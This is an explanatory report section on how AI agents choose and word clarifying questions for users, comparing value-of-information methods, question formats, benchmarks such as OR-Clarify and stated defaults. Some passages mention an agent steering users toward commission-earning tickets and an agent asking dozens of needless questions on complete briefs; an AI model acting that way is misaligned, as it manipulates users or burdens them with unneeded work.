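The calculation took more than three hours to prepare, even for a small problem with four outcomes and six decisions, though choosing each question afterwards took only hundredths of a second. Boutilier calls his results preliminary and reports that the procedure often looped or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of long-run value were too rough. The example is still a useful warning against stopping as soon as no single question seems worthwhile.

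### Minimax regret when there is no prior

Expected utility requires a probability for every set of weights, and a new agent with no records of similar users may have no good basis for those probabilities. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) instead uses only the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. An option's *maximum regret* is the most the user could lose by getting that option instead of their best one, under any utility function in the set. The *minimax regret* rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

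In the flight example, a user who cares only about price would lose 0.2 by taking the direct flight, and one who cares only about convenience would lose 0.8 by taking the connecting flight. Under the rule, the agent therefore books the direct flight, with a regret of at most 0.2. If the agent first asks the user to make the comparison that divides the weights at 0.5 and learns that the weight on price is higher, the direct flight could still be 0.2 worse than the connecting one. Asking for the comparison at 0.8 instead reduces the possible regret to zero.

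The two approaches can lead to different decisions about whether to ask at all. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.03, an agent that uses expected utility will book the direct flight without asking, since the answer would raise utility by only 0.020 on average. An agent that must keep the possible regret below 0.05 will ask.

Critics consider minimax regret too cautious, because a single extreme set of weights that hardly anyone holds can determine the choice. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good priors over utility functions are hard to obtain, and that a good average result doesn't help a user whose own result is poor. They say corporate buyers have objected to automated systems that couldn't guarantee a limit on how much money the buyers were missing out on.

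Their most successful strategy considers the option the system would recommend now and the alternative that could beat it by the most. It then asks about whichever uncertain part of these two options' utilities has the widest range. In a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility parameters, this cut the average minimax regret from about 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions. A strategy that always halved the widest range anywhere in the model did much worse, because it asked about cars that the company couldn't supply. As with EIG, reducing uncertainty in general worked less well than asking about what affected the decision.

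Eighty questions would be far too many for booking a flight, though the researchers consider such numbers reasonable for high-stakes purchases. The simulated users also never made a mistake. A wrong answer matters more here than under expected utility, because each answer permanently rules out every utility function that contradicts it, even if one of those is the true one. In the experiments, users answered questions about whether a parameter was above or below some value. Boutilier and colleagues also propose, but didn't test, asking the user to compare the two options directly, which in the Berlin example would again mean asking about the two real flights.

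### Asking about the options worth recommending

An agent can show the user several flights to offer one the user will like or to learn the user's preferences from the choice. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed that, under quite general conditions, the same set of options is best for both purposes, even though a flight the agent already expects the user to like might seem to reveal little.

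A set of options can be valued as a recommendation or as a question. Its value as a recommendation is the average utility of the option the user picks from it. Its value as a question is the average utility of the best option the agent can choose from the whole catalogue after learning that pick. The second value is never lower than the first, because the agent can always give the user the option they picked.

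The agent can turn any set of options it might ask about into a recommendation set by replacing each option with what it would recommend if the user picked that option. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the original set's value as a question. So no set makes a better question than the best recommendation set.

In the flight example, the pair of real flights is worth 0.72 as a recommendation, and the direct flight alone is worth 0.70. If the agent asks about a made-up pair that divides the weights at 0.5, it will recommend the direct flight whichever of the two the user picks. Replacing the made-up flights with those recommendations leaves only the direct flight, worth 0.70.

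The options with the highest individual scores usually don't make the best set. Two nearly identical direct flights might rank first and second for the average user, but showing both would hardly help anyone. The connecting flight adds more than the second direct flight because it is best for users whom the direct flights don't suit.

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), a later summary by the same researchers, sets out the conditions for this result. It covers only questions that ask the user to choose from a set of a fixed size, and it counts only the value of the next answer. It is exact if users always pick their favourite. It also holds if every other option has a small, constant chance of being picked by mistake, provided that the agent may use a smaller set. Under a logistic choice rule such as Bradley–Terry, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question.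 For example, a made-up pair of flights that divides the weights at the same point but differs more in price and convenience would get slightly more reliable answers than the real pair.

A similar result holds for minimax regret when the user answers without mistakes. In both settings, finding a good set to recommend takes much less computation than scoring every possible question. For a catalogue of 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier report that an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best recommendation set. An approximation that repeatedly applies the replacement step took 0.05 seconds.

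This is a strong reason for an agent that has found a few suitable bookings to show them before asking anything abstract. The user can also accept one immediately and end the conversation.

The advice is less reliable when the agent is still discovering what options exist. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies programs that evolve better solutions while asking a person which they prefer. It warns that always asking about the current best solution can leave the search stuck on one that is better only than its close neighbours. This doesn't contradict Viappiani and Boutilier, whose proof applies to a known catalogue and to planning only one question ahead. Of the methods the paper reviews, only two use an estimate of their own uncertainty to choose questions. The rest pick at random, show a varied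 sample or always ask about the current best.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Robots also learn from comparisons. A person might watch two ways of driving round an obstacle and pick the one they prefer, and the robot uses such answers to estimate how much weight the person puts on speed or safety. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons that would remove as many hypotheses about the person's weights as possible. In 2019, Erdem Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing comparisons by information gain instead, because it favours questions that people find easy to answer.

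The difference comes from how each score treats mistakes. When users make mistakes, an answer rarely rules out a hypothesis. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that answer if the hypothesis were true, and counts the lost probability as removed. If the agent expects A and B equally often, either answer removes half of the total, which is the most a question can guarantee. But the agent also expects A and B equally often when the two options are identical.

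The table shows both scores for pairs of flights that divide the weights at 0.5, with *T* set to 0.1. In each pair, one flight is better on price by the amount shown and the other is better on convenience by the same amount.

| Difference between the flights | Probability removed by either answer | EIG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.06 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.54 bits |
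| 1.0 | 50% | 0.76 bits |

Removal measured this way doesn't distinguish a pointless question from a good one, and neither does the entropy of the reply. EIG accounts for unreliable answers, so it gives higher scores to questions that compare clearly different flights.

A clear difference between two flights makes the comparison easy for most users, but anyone whose weight is close to the dividing point will still find them about equally good. Chajewska and colleagues measured how far their questions were from each woman's point of indifference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.41 for the first question and 0.13 for the third. Questions tend to get harder as the agent learns more, because the weights it is still considering are closer to the user's true one.

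### OPEN brings comparisons to language models

All these methods need someone to supply the attributes and score every option. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to do both and a Bayesian calculation to choose the questions. They called the system OPEN and tested it on recommending news articles.

GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect what someone reads, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN starts with a wide range of possible weights for each feature, widest for those ranked highest. It represents this range as a sample of imaginary users, each with their own ten weights. Each question compares two articles that have two features each, which gives 990 possible comparisons. OPEN calculates the EIG of each comparison under the Bradley–Terry rule, and GPT-4 turns the one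 with the highest EIG into a readable question with two example headlines. After the user picks one, OPEN gives more weight to the imaginary users who would probably have made the same choice, then draws a new sample based on them.

The researchers recruited 39 to 48 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The score added up, over time, how much better the system predicted those choices than it had at the start of the conversation. A method that learned quickly therefore scored higher than one that reached the same accuracy later.

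The full system scored highest. GPT-4 predicted the choices less accurately than OPEN's weights did from the same questions and answers. The score was also lower when GPT-4 wrote the comparisons and OPEN made the predictions, which suggests that the calculation chose better questions than GPT-4 did. Participants who saw the raw feature lists instead of GPT-4's wording expressed their preferences much less accurately.

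When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions were far more useful than comparisons from either source. OPEN's overall lead depended on its weights, which couldn't make use of free-text answers. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for keeping an explicit record of the user's weights than for asking only comparison questions.

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned. A ranking that puts price above convenience doesn't show whether price matters slightly more or ten times as much. Participants' impressions were also unreliable. They felt that GPT-4's own comparisons had covered their preferences well, but agreed with this much less after seeing the test articles.

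The study covers one task, one language model and about 40 people per version, each of whom made 15 test choices. The features were fixed in advance, so a reader who cared mainly about an article's length could not have shown it.

### What newer systems add

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to combine explicit weights with less rigid conversation. Like OPEN, *GUIDE* (2026) scores comparisons by EIG and uses the Bradley–Terry rule, but it can also update the same belief from free text. If a user says "I love volatility", a language model rates what the statement implies for each attribute, and the system raises its estimate of the user's tolerance for risk. The update depends on the language model's interpretation, so if the model misreads the statement, the system treats the misreading as something the user said.

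GUIDE also asks about rules. A user might refuse to fly with a certain airline, whatever the discount. A sum of weighted scores can't represent that refusal, because it always allows enough of one good to make up for another. It also can't represent a condition, such as wanting a direct flight only when travelling with children. An agent should probably ask about firm limits before measuring trade-offs.

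Another approach is to choose an item first and then ask about it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes PEBOL, which uses methods from Bayesian optimization to guide the questions a language model writes. One method, Thompson sampling, draws a set of preferences at random from the current belief and picks the item that would be best if they were correct. Another, upper confidence bound, rates each item as highly as the agent's uncertainty reasonably allows and picks the top one. Both favour items the agent already expects the user to like, but sometimes pick items it knows less about. In its film test, BED-LLM used no weights and instead generated whole descriptions of a person's taste.

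Rating scales are a simpler alternative. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a prompted model that asks, for example, how much detail the user wants from 1 to 5. Ratings work for settings the agent can adjust separately, but they reveal little about trade-offs. A traveller can give both price and convenience a 5, which doesn't help the agent choose between a cheaper flight and a more convenient one.

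### Preferences that form during the questions

All the calculations above assume that the user's weights are stable and that questions only reveal them. Boutilier's planning model explicitly keeps the utility function the same from one question to the next. Yet in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), Viappiani and Boutilier cite work in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct some of their preferences while making a decision. A user who has never thought about changing planes may form an opinion only when the agent asks.

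How the agent asks can affect what it finds. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person, and that the order of the questions changes the final values. Suppose the agent asks one user whether they would change planes to save €20, then raises the saving until they say yes. With another user who has identical tastes, it starts at €200 and lowers the saving until they say no. The model would predict the same minimum acceptable saving for both users, but their answers might differ.

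If the first question suggests an opinion to the user, that is more serious than random mistakes in the answers, because repeated questions can average out random mistakes but can also reinforce the suggested opinion. The agent will grow more confident in either case, so high confidence doesn't show that it has found a preference the user held before the conversation.

Viappiani and Boutilier accept the problem but argue that a system still needs good methods for finding out preferences, whether users construct them or already have them. They also see helping users discover what they want as an important part of a recommender's job. That is reasonable if the user ends up with a view they are happy to act on. The danger is greater when the agent, or the company behind it, benefits from a particular answer. For example, an agent that earns a commission on expensive tickets could ask only about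 the discomforts of cheap ones.

None of these studies tests how much a language model's questions change what people want, so practical advice has to rest on reasoning. Comparisons between real bookings seem safer than abstract comparisons because the user will get what they choose. The agent can mention the main advantage of each option and vary which it names first. It should also be cautious about reusing the answer. A user who picked the direct flight to Berlin has shown which of those two flights they wanted that day, but a preference weight calculated from that choice may not apply to a family holiday.

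## Yes/no, multiple-choice or open question

Once an agent has decided what to ask about, it can word the question in several ways. For the Berlin trip, it could ask "Do you want to arrive the evening before?", offer "the evening before" and "the same morning" as options, or ask "When do you want to arrive?" The user knows the same thing in all three cases, but the wording affects how much of it the agent learns and how much work the user has to do.

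### How much an answer can tell the agent

An answer can't carry more information than the entropy of the possible replies. A yes/no answer therefore yields at most 1 bit, and a choice among *m* options at most log₂ *m* bits, which is 1.58 for three options, 2 for four and 3 for eight. Doubling the number of options raises the maximum by only one bit but doubles what the user has to read. The agent gets the maximum only if it thinks every option is equally likely and the user makes no mistakes. Offering the Berlin user all four combinations of day and seat would yield 1.47 bits instead of 2, because the agent considers two of the combinations unlikely.

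An open answer has no such limit, since the user can type anything. Its expected information gain still can't exceed the entropy of the agent's belief, so "When do you want to arrive, and where do you like to sit?" would also score 1.47 bits. The main reason to ask an open question is that the user may name an interpretation the agent never listed, but the score doesn't include this benefit unless the agent has reserved some probability for "something else".

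An open answer can convey much more than a yes or no. In programming tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues, agents that asked what a program should return for a given input solved between 6 and 24 percentage points more tasks on the harder set of problems than agents that asked the user to confirm or reject a proposed test. But the replies came from a program rather than a person. A program can work out the correct output at once, while a person might need several minutes.

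Open questions are also the hardest to score in advance, because the agent has to allow for every way of phrasing the reply. "The evening before", "Monday night" and "early enough to sleep properly" may all mean the same thing. Variation in wording that is unrelated to the interpretation adds the same amount to both terms of the second EIG formula, so in theory it cancels out. But in practice the agent estimates both terms from a handful of simulated replies, so it should group replies with the same meaning before measuring their entropy.

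*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure how much information free-form questions provide in a game where one model tries to identify an object that another has in mind. The first tracks how the guesser's belief shifts over a set of concepts, using a language model to rate each concept's relevance. The second filters the possible objects using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and measures the drop in entropy. Both use a limited set of concepts or objects instead of all possible sentences, so they depend on that set including what matters.

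### How much work the answer takes

A yes/no question gives the user one proposal to judge, a multiple-choice question gives them several to compare, and an open question makes them compose a reply. Yes/no questions may not take the least effort overall, though, because the agent may need to ask more of them.

In a simple model of the trade-off, let *f* be the effort a user spends stopping to deal with a question, and *r* the effort of reading and judging one proposal. A yes/no question takes *f* + *r*, and a list of *m* options takes *f* + *mr*. If *m* interpretations are equally likely, the agent needs log₂ *m* yes/no questions to find the right one. A single list of four takes less effort than two yes/no questions if *f* is more than twice *r*. For a list of eight, *f* has to be more than 2.5 times *r*, and for a list of sixteen, more than four times. One list is better for a user who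 has gone off to do something else, because each interruption takes them a lot of effort. Someone already chatting with the agent may find a few quick yes/no questions easier.

In the Berlin example, the agent's best plan so far was to ask only about the day, for a total loss of 1.1 units (0.6 for the question and 0.5 for the risk of a wrong seat). Suppose it instead offers the four combinations of day and seat as options. The answer settles both, so the only loss is the effort of answering. The four-option question is better if that effort is below 1.1 units, which means that including the seat must add less effort than the 0.5 units of risk it removes.

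That margin disappears quickly if a longer list leads to mistakes. Each extra percentage point of users who click the wrong day adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the expected loss. The four-option question then has to take less than 0.9 units of effort with one extra percentage point of mistakes, and less than 0.5 with three, which is below the 0.6 that the plain question about the day takes.

Listing combinations also becomes impractical as the number of details grows. Five details with two values each make 32 combinations. If the agent asks about each detail separately in one message, the user reads ten short options instead of 32 long ones. For the Berlin flight, the message would have one line for the day and another for the seat, and the same limit of 1.1 would apply.

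### When the right answer is not on the list

The formats differ most when the user wants something the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose a user wants to arrive two days before an event, but the agent has considered only the evening before and the same morning. A forced choice between those two options doesn't let the user express this preference. A yes/no question can also mislead the agent, even when the user answers accurately. If the agent asks "Do you want to arrive the evening before?", the user will say "no", and the agent will wrongly conclude that they want to arrive the same morning.

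With a "none of these" option, like the one in the film test of BED-LLM, the user can tell the agent that its list is wrong, but the agent needs another question to find out what the user wants. With a free-text option, the user can give the correction in the same reply. This option can be worth adding even when the agent is fairly sure of its list. If one Berlin user in a hundred wants a day that isn't listed, and a forced choice would leave that user with a ticket that is 20 units worse, the free-text option avoids an average loss of 0.2 units per user, which probably outweighs the effort of reading one more short line.

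### GATE, an early comparison with people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested several question formats with 388 people. In its approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes and then predicted that person's decisions on new cases. The three tasks covered which articles someone would want to read, when (if ever) they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses, including unusual ones, software should accept as valid.

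Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to question a person in one of three ways. It could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. It could ask yes/no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed articles about health. Or it could ask open questions, such as what the person's hobbies were and why they enjoyed them. They expected open questions to draw out the broadest information but thought some might be too broad or too hard to answer.

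For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, as they would in a prompt. In the article task, some labelled existing articles, which the system picked either at random or to cover a range of subjects. Answers to GATE's questions often gave the model more useful information than the paragraphs or labels did. Participants also said that answering the questions took less effort, and that the questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

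These findings support asking people questions over leaving them to describe everything. They are weaker evidence about which question format works best, because participants could type as much as they liked in reply to any question. A participant who was asked whether they enjoyed articles about health could answer "yes, but only about sleep", which conveys more than a click on "yes". An agent can also ask a simple question and leave room for a longer reply.

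Li and colleagues also scored each method by averaging how much the model's predictions had improved after each minute of questioning. This score suits comparisons between formats because it accounts for answering time. To score as well as yes/no questions, an open question that takes a minute to answer has to improve the predictions as much as all the yes/no questions a person could answer in that minute. Measuring improvement per question instead would favour formats that ask for a lot at once.

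### OR-Clarify, a test with missing requirements

A business problem often has a specific rule that the user forgot to mention, whereas preferences about articles have no official right answer. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-Clarify, a benchmark of such business problems. OR stands for operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and factory schedules. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent has to find out what is missing before anyone turns the description into equations. For example, if the user doesn't say whether a courier must return to the starting point, an agent that assumes a round trip will solve the wrong problem.

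Ge and colleagues call a description complete if every plausible way of filling in the remaining details leads to the same mathematical structure. This is a strict version of the rule that a question should affect what the agent does. A missing detail makes the description incomplete only if it could change the goal, the constraints or the decisions in the model.

Each test case starts as a complete problem description, split into single facts. The business setting and the numbers stay visible, and about half of the remaining facts are hidden at random. Facts that the visible text already settles are not hidden. For example, if the text says that a factory has 15,000 production hours, it already implies a limit on output, so that limit isn't hidden. Whether the factory may deliver some units late can be hidden, because a demand for 1,000 units doesn't settle it.

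The resulting 100 cases had 178 hidden requirements. Of these, 158 were core, meaning that without them the model could be incomplete, materially wrong or about a different problem. A simulated user knew the hidden facts but answered only what the agent asked. Another language model then judged which requirements the agent had asked about before the agent declared itself ready. The main score is the percentage of runs in which the agent recovered every core requirement, based on five runs of each of the 94 cases that have at least one.

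With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, the three formats gave these results.

| Format | Recovered every core requirement | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, one of which the user must pick | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.40 |
| Three options and free text | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.35 |
| Open questions | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.23 |

The free-text option was associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points and no extra questions. In 132 of 1,129 multiple-choice questions, or nearly 12%, none of the agent's three options was right, and the simulated user typed a correction every time. Ge and colleagues warn that the gain doesn't measure how much the free-text option helped, because the two versions of the agent may have asked different questions. With only 94 cases, chance could also explain much of the gap between any two of these scores.

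Forced options may even look better here than they should, because the rule gives credit for asking about the right requirement and doesn't require the option the user picked to be true. If the judge applied the rule literally, an agent could get credit for asking whether the courier returns to the depot even though none of its options described the real arrangement.

Ge and colleagues also compared open questions with three options and free text on four models.

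| Model | Open questions | Three options and free text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49–50% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49–50% | 44.9% |
| Opus-4.8 | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The choice of model made more difference than the question format. Offering options helped one model slightly, open questions helped two, and the strongest model did equally well with both.

All four models asked fewer questions when they had to write options; Opus-4.8 asked 2.9 instead of 3.5. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 may have scored lower partly because they stopped sooner. Options seem to help Opus-4.8 slightly, since it recovered just as much with fewer questions.

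The benchmark can't measure the main strength of open questions, which is that people may add useful facts on their own. A real user who is asked about delivery deadlines might add that one of the drivers can't work on Fridays. The simulated user never volunteers anything, and the judge gives no credit for a fact that the agent didn't ask about. It also gives no credit for a general question like "Are there any other rules I should know about?", although a real user might answer with the missing rule. The results therefore only compare how well the formats work once an agent has thought of the right subject.

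### InterOPT and the number of questions

Ge and colleagues also designed InterOPT, an agent for these tasks that keeps a free-text list of gaps. In the first of two stages in each turn, the agent looks for missing requirements in six areas: goals and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, practical constraints, time limits, how people or things in the problem relate to each other, and which rules are firm. It can add up to three gaps to its list.

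In the other stage, the agent decides whether to ask or stop. If it asks, it drafts three questions, each addressing a listed gap it hasn't asked about yet. A selector then picks one. It prioritizes questions that could change the goal, then those about constraints and scope, and then considers the risk of a silent assumption. InterOPT doesn't calculate probabilities, so it uses this order instead of a value-of-information score.

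The table compares InterOPT with simpler versions of it and with two earlier systems, GATE and ORPilot, that Ge and colleagues adapted to the benchmark. ORPilot interviews the user about the goal, decisions, constraints and data. Every system in the table used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Format | Method | Recovered every core requirement | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
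| Options and free text | Basic agent | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Options and free text | InterOPT, gap list only | 61.5% | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Options and free text | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |
| Open | Basic agent | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| Open | ORPilot | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |

The 67.5% is the highest score in the study, but the agent needed about ten questions to reach it. Each case has fewer than two hidden requirements on average, so most of those questions recovered nothing. Across all 500 runs, InterOPT recovered 156 more requirements than the basic agent but asked about 3,800 more questions, or roughly 25 for each extra requirement. A company planning its delivery network might accept that many questions, but few people booking a flight would.

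The version with only the gap list is a better compromise. It asked about 2.5 more questions than the basic agent and scored 11 percentage points higher. Adding the drafting and selection stage raised the score by another 6 points but doubled the number of questions. With open questions, the same stage cut the average number of questions from 9.5 to 4.8 and raised the score from 50.6% to 53.8%. Ge and colleagues do not explain why the format reverses the stage's effect on the number of questions.

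InterOPT asked twice as many questions when it offered options, so its scores don't show that options are better than open questions. At about 4.9 questions per run, ORPilot reached 58.3% with open questions and the gap-list version reached 61.5% with options. This comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that the format matters little when the number of questions is the same.

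Stopping too early was the larger problem in the open format. InterOPT declared itself ready in almost every run, and the judge considered this premature in 41% of them. The gap list doesn't prevent this, because the agent may stop before asking about every gap. A gap also counts as asked once the agent has asked about it, even if the reply didn't settle it.

### How people respond to options

OR-Clarify's simulated user reads every option and never gets impatient. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård et al., 2025) tested options and free text with 50 people playing clients preparing to meet a graphic designer. Each person used one of four versions of a questionnaire. Two were conversations led by an AI, and two were ordinary forms. In each pair, one version asked for free text and the other mainly offered answers to choose from.

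With the AI present, the answers people chose were clearer than those they wrote, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The scale measured whether an answer was in complete, grammatical sentences, so an option written by a language model will usually score well whether or not it says what the client wanted. Without the AI, fixed options were only about 0.06 points clearer than free text, according to the published differences, so most of the extra clarity seems to come from the AI having written the options.

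People rated the versions with options as significantly less dependable, a measure that covers how predictable and controllable a system feels. Their comments suggest some reasons. One participant found the AI version "too closed and mechanical" when the options didn't fit. This person called the button for answering in one's own words "a clear strength", but wanted the text box open from the start instead of having to press the button and wait.

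One person who used the plain free-text form found some questions hard to answer properly because they weren't sure how much freedom they had. A list of options shows what kind of answer the agent expects, and an open question can do the same with an example or two. But examples can also narrow what people think of. According to design research reviewed by Paludan and colleagues, it is better not to show existing solutions when the aim is something new, while precise requirements such as a price range work well when the aim is a suitable result. An agent helping to choose a logo therefore has more reason to start with an open question than one booking a flight.

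Options may also make it easier to answer without thinking. Paludan and colleagues cite survey research showing that people, especially in online surveys, often give an answer that is just good enough because an accurate one takes more effort. Someone doing this will click the nearest option even when there is a text box below it. In OR-Clarify, the simulated user typed a correction every time none of the options fitted. Real users probably do so less often, so free text should help them less than it did in the benchmark.

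None of these 50 people had a real project at stake, and one researcher rated all the answers, though without knowing which version each came from. The ratings and comments don't show whether a designer would have produced better work from one format than from another.

### Changing the format during a conversation

An agent can use more than one format. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MPQC, a system that asks questions before it designs a web page or an advertising banner. It plans several questions ahead, asks one, and revises the plan based on the reply. The name comes from model predictive control, an engineering method that steers a machine by repeatedly planning a few steps ahead and carrying out only the next one.

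*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a sequence of open, multiple-choice and yes/no questions and adapts as the user answers or rejects them. The system estimates whether the user would answer a question, and uses this estimate to favour formats that take less effort, such as yes/no. A refusal is also useful information, since it suggests that the question took too much effort to answer.

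In tests on both kinds of design, A-MPQC matched the user's intent better and took less effort than strategies that always used multiple-choice or always used open questions. However, a language model simulated the user and estimated the effort. It can judge that an open question is long or complicated, but it doesn't get tired or have other things to do. The result supports mixing formats in principle, but doesn't show that the system's balance is right for people.

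An agent that knows little can reasonably begin with an open question, because it can't yet write good options. The reply may suggest what to list in the next question. As fewer possibilities remain, multiple-choice and yes/no questions become more suitable because the agent is less likely to omit one. An agent that already has a good idea of the possibilities can skip the open question. For the Berlin flight, an open question would only make the user type an answer they could have clicked.

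### Choosing a format and writing the options

The choice depends mainly on whether the agent can list the likely answers and whether the user would find it easier to recognize the answer or supply it.

| What the agent needs | Format | Example for the Berlin booking |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that is either true or false | Yes/no, with room to add a comment | "Will anyone be travelling with you?" |
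| One of a few known possibilities | Two to four options and free text | "Arrive the evening before or the same morning?" |
| Several separate details, each with a few values | One message with a short list for each detail | One line for the day and one for the seat |
| A number, a name or text the user can copy | A narrow open question | "What is your frequent-flyer number?" |
| Something the agent can't predict | A broad open question, with an example if needed | "Does anything else about this trip matter to you?" |

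Open questions can work well when they are narrow. A user can type a frequent-flyer number or paste an error message in a few seconds, and no list of options could include the right answer. Broad open questions take more effort to answer, and the agent can't predict what it will learn from them. One near the start or just before the agent acts is probably enough. If one value is much more likely than the others, the agent may be able to state it as a proposed default instead of asking.

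When the agent writes options, each one should lead to a different action. "Evening before" and "around dinner time the day before" would lead to the same booking, so listing both only gives the user more to read. The options also shouldn't overlap. A user offered "a direct flight" and "a cheap flight" may want both, so the agent can't conclude from one choice that the user doesn't care about the other. If several answers can be true together, the agent should let the user select more than one.

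The list should usually include the most likely interpretations, because users who want anything else can type it. An unlikely interpretation may belong there too if missing it would do serious harm. If the agent leaves out same-morning arrival because its probability is only 10%, some of the users who want it will click "the evening before" to save time, and each of them will lose 20 units. Leaving out an unusual seat would do much less harm.

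The options should describe results that the user would recognize. Someone who runs a delivery business may not know whether their route is "open" or "closed" in the mathematical sense, but they know whether the courier has to bring the van back. Three or four options are usually enough, because each further one adds little information. The text box should be visible next to the options and ready to type in.

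Users also need a way to change an earlier answer. In the study by Paludan and colleagues, participants using both AI versions complained that they couldn't go back. This matters more for an agent that asks one question at a time, because a later question can reveal a problem with an earlier choice. For example, a user who asked to arrive the evening before may change their mind after learning that the only evening flight lands at midnight.

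## Stating a default and letting the user object

Yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions all hold up the task until the user replies. With a *proposed default*, the agent states what it will assume and goes ahead unless the user objects. For the Berlin trip, it might write, "At 3 p.m. I'll book a flight for the evening before, with an aisle seat. Tell me if you'd like something else."

### What happens if the user doesn't reply

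"Shall I book the evening before, with an aisle seat?" makes the same proposal as a stated default, but it is a yes/no confirmation. If the user doesn't reply, the agent buys nothing, whereas with a default it buys the ticket. If the agent assumes these details without telling the user, it also buys the ticket, but the user has no chance to object.

In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) advises that a trivial question may be better stated as an assumption the user can correct. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. If the user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that three well-known teams share, the model should ask which one they mean unless it already knows whom they support.

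A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* tells an agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed without asking about it, and document it after finishing the work. This is fine for a draft or code that the user can easily change, but not for a non-refundable ticket, because the user would learn of the assumption only after the purchase.

An agent can also pick up defaults from the websites it uses, such as a seat or an insurance policy that a booking page has already selected. If the agent clicks past them, it accepts them without telling the user. *Morae* (2025), a system that pauses when the user has a choice to make, instructs its agent to point out such values, explain what accepting them would mean, and ask for confirmation if the request doesn't make the user's choice clear.

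To state an assumption, the agent has to keep track of it. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent that prepared engineering designs from written briefs marked some details as assumed. Without restrictions, it asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Allowing questions only about the marked details stopped this, but three previously correct designs came out wrong because the agent didn't ask about details it had marked. A program could copy such marks into a notice, so that the user would see them even if the agent didn't raise them.

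### The default for the Berlin flight

The agent's best guess, an evening flight with an aisle seat, has a probability of 0.45, so it is wrong in some respect 55% of the time. If nobody reads the notice, the expected loss is the same 2.5 units as for booking without asking. Suppose that reading the notice takes 0.1 units of effort and correcting it takes 0.6. A user who reads it then loses 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.43 units on average, and gets the right ticket. If the user reads it with probability *r*, the expected total is

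(1 − *r*) × 2.5 + *r* × 0.43 = 2.5 − 2.07*r*.

| Chance that the user reads the notice | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 |
| 50% | 1.47 |
| 68% | 1.09 |
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.43 |

Asking only about the day had a total of 1.1, so stating the default is better when *r* is above about 68%. Stating the default is better than assuming it silently whenever *r* is above zero.

Almost all of the notice's benefit comes from the tenth of users who want to arrive the same morning. They lose an average of 20.5 units if they miss it, while reading and correcting it takes them 0.7. For everyone else, the notice takes an average of 0.4 units and prevents an average loss of 0.5. The agent therefore needs the reading rate among the users it has guessed wrong about. If 90% of the evening travellers read the notice but only half of the morning travellers do, the overall reading rate is 86%, but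 the expected total is 1.43 units, which is worse than asking.

A yes/no confirmation takes more effort because even users who agree have to reply. If everyone reads it and puts any correction in the reply, the total is 0.7, and a default beats that only when *r* exceeds about 87%. But people can click "yes" without reading. If they read a confirmation no more often than a notice, the default is better at every reading rate, because the confirmation catches no more mistakes and requires more replies. A confirmation is worth the extra effort only if having to answer makes enough more people read it.

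### How often people keep a default

Behavioural scientists have studied defaults mostly on forms. A form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors (opt-in) or if they don't (opt-out). *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results comparing opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. Where people had only two choices, the increase averaged about 27 percentage points.

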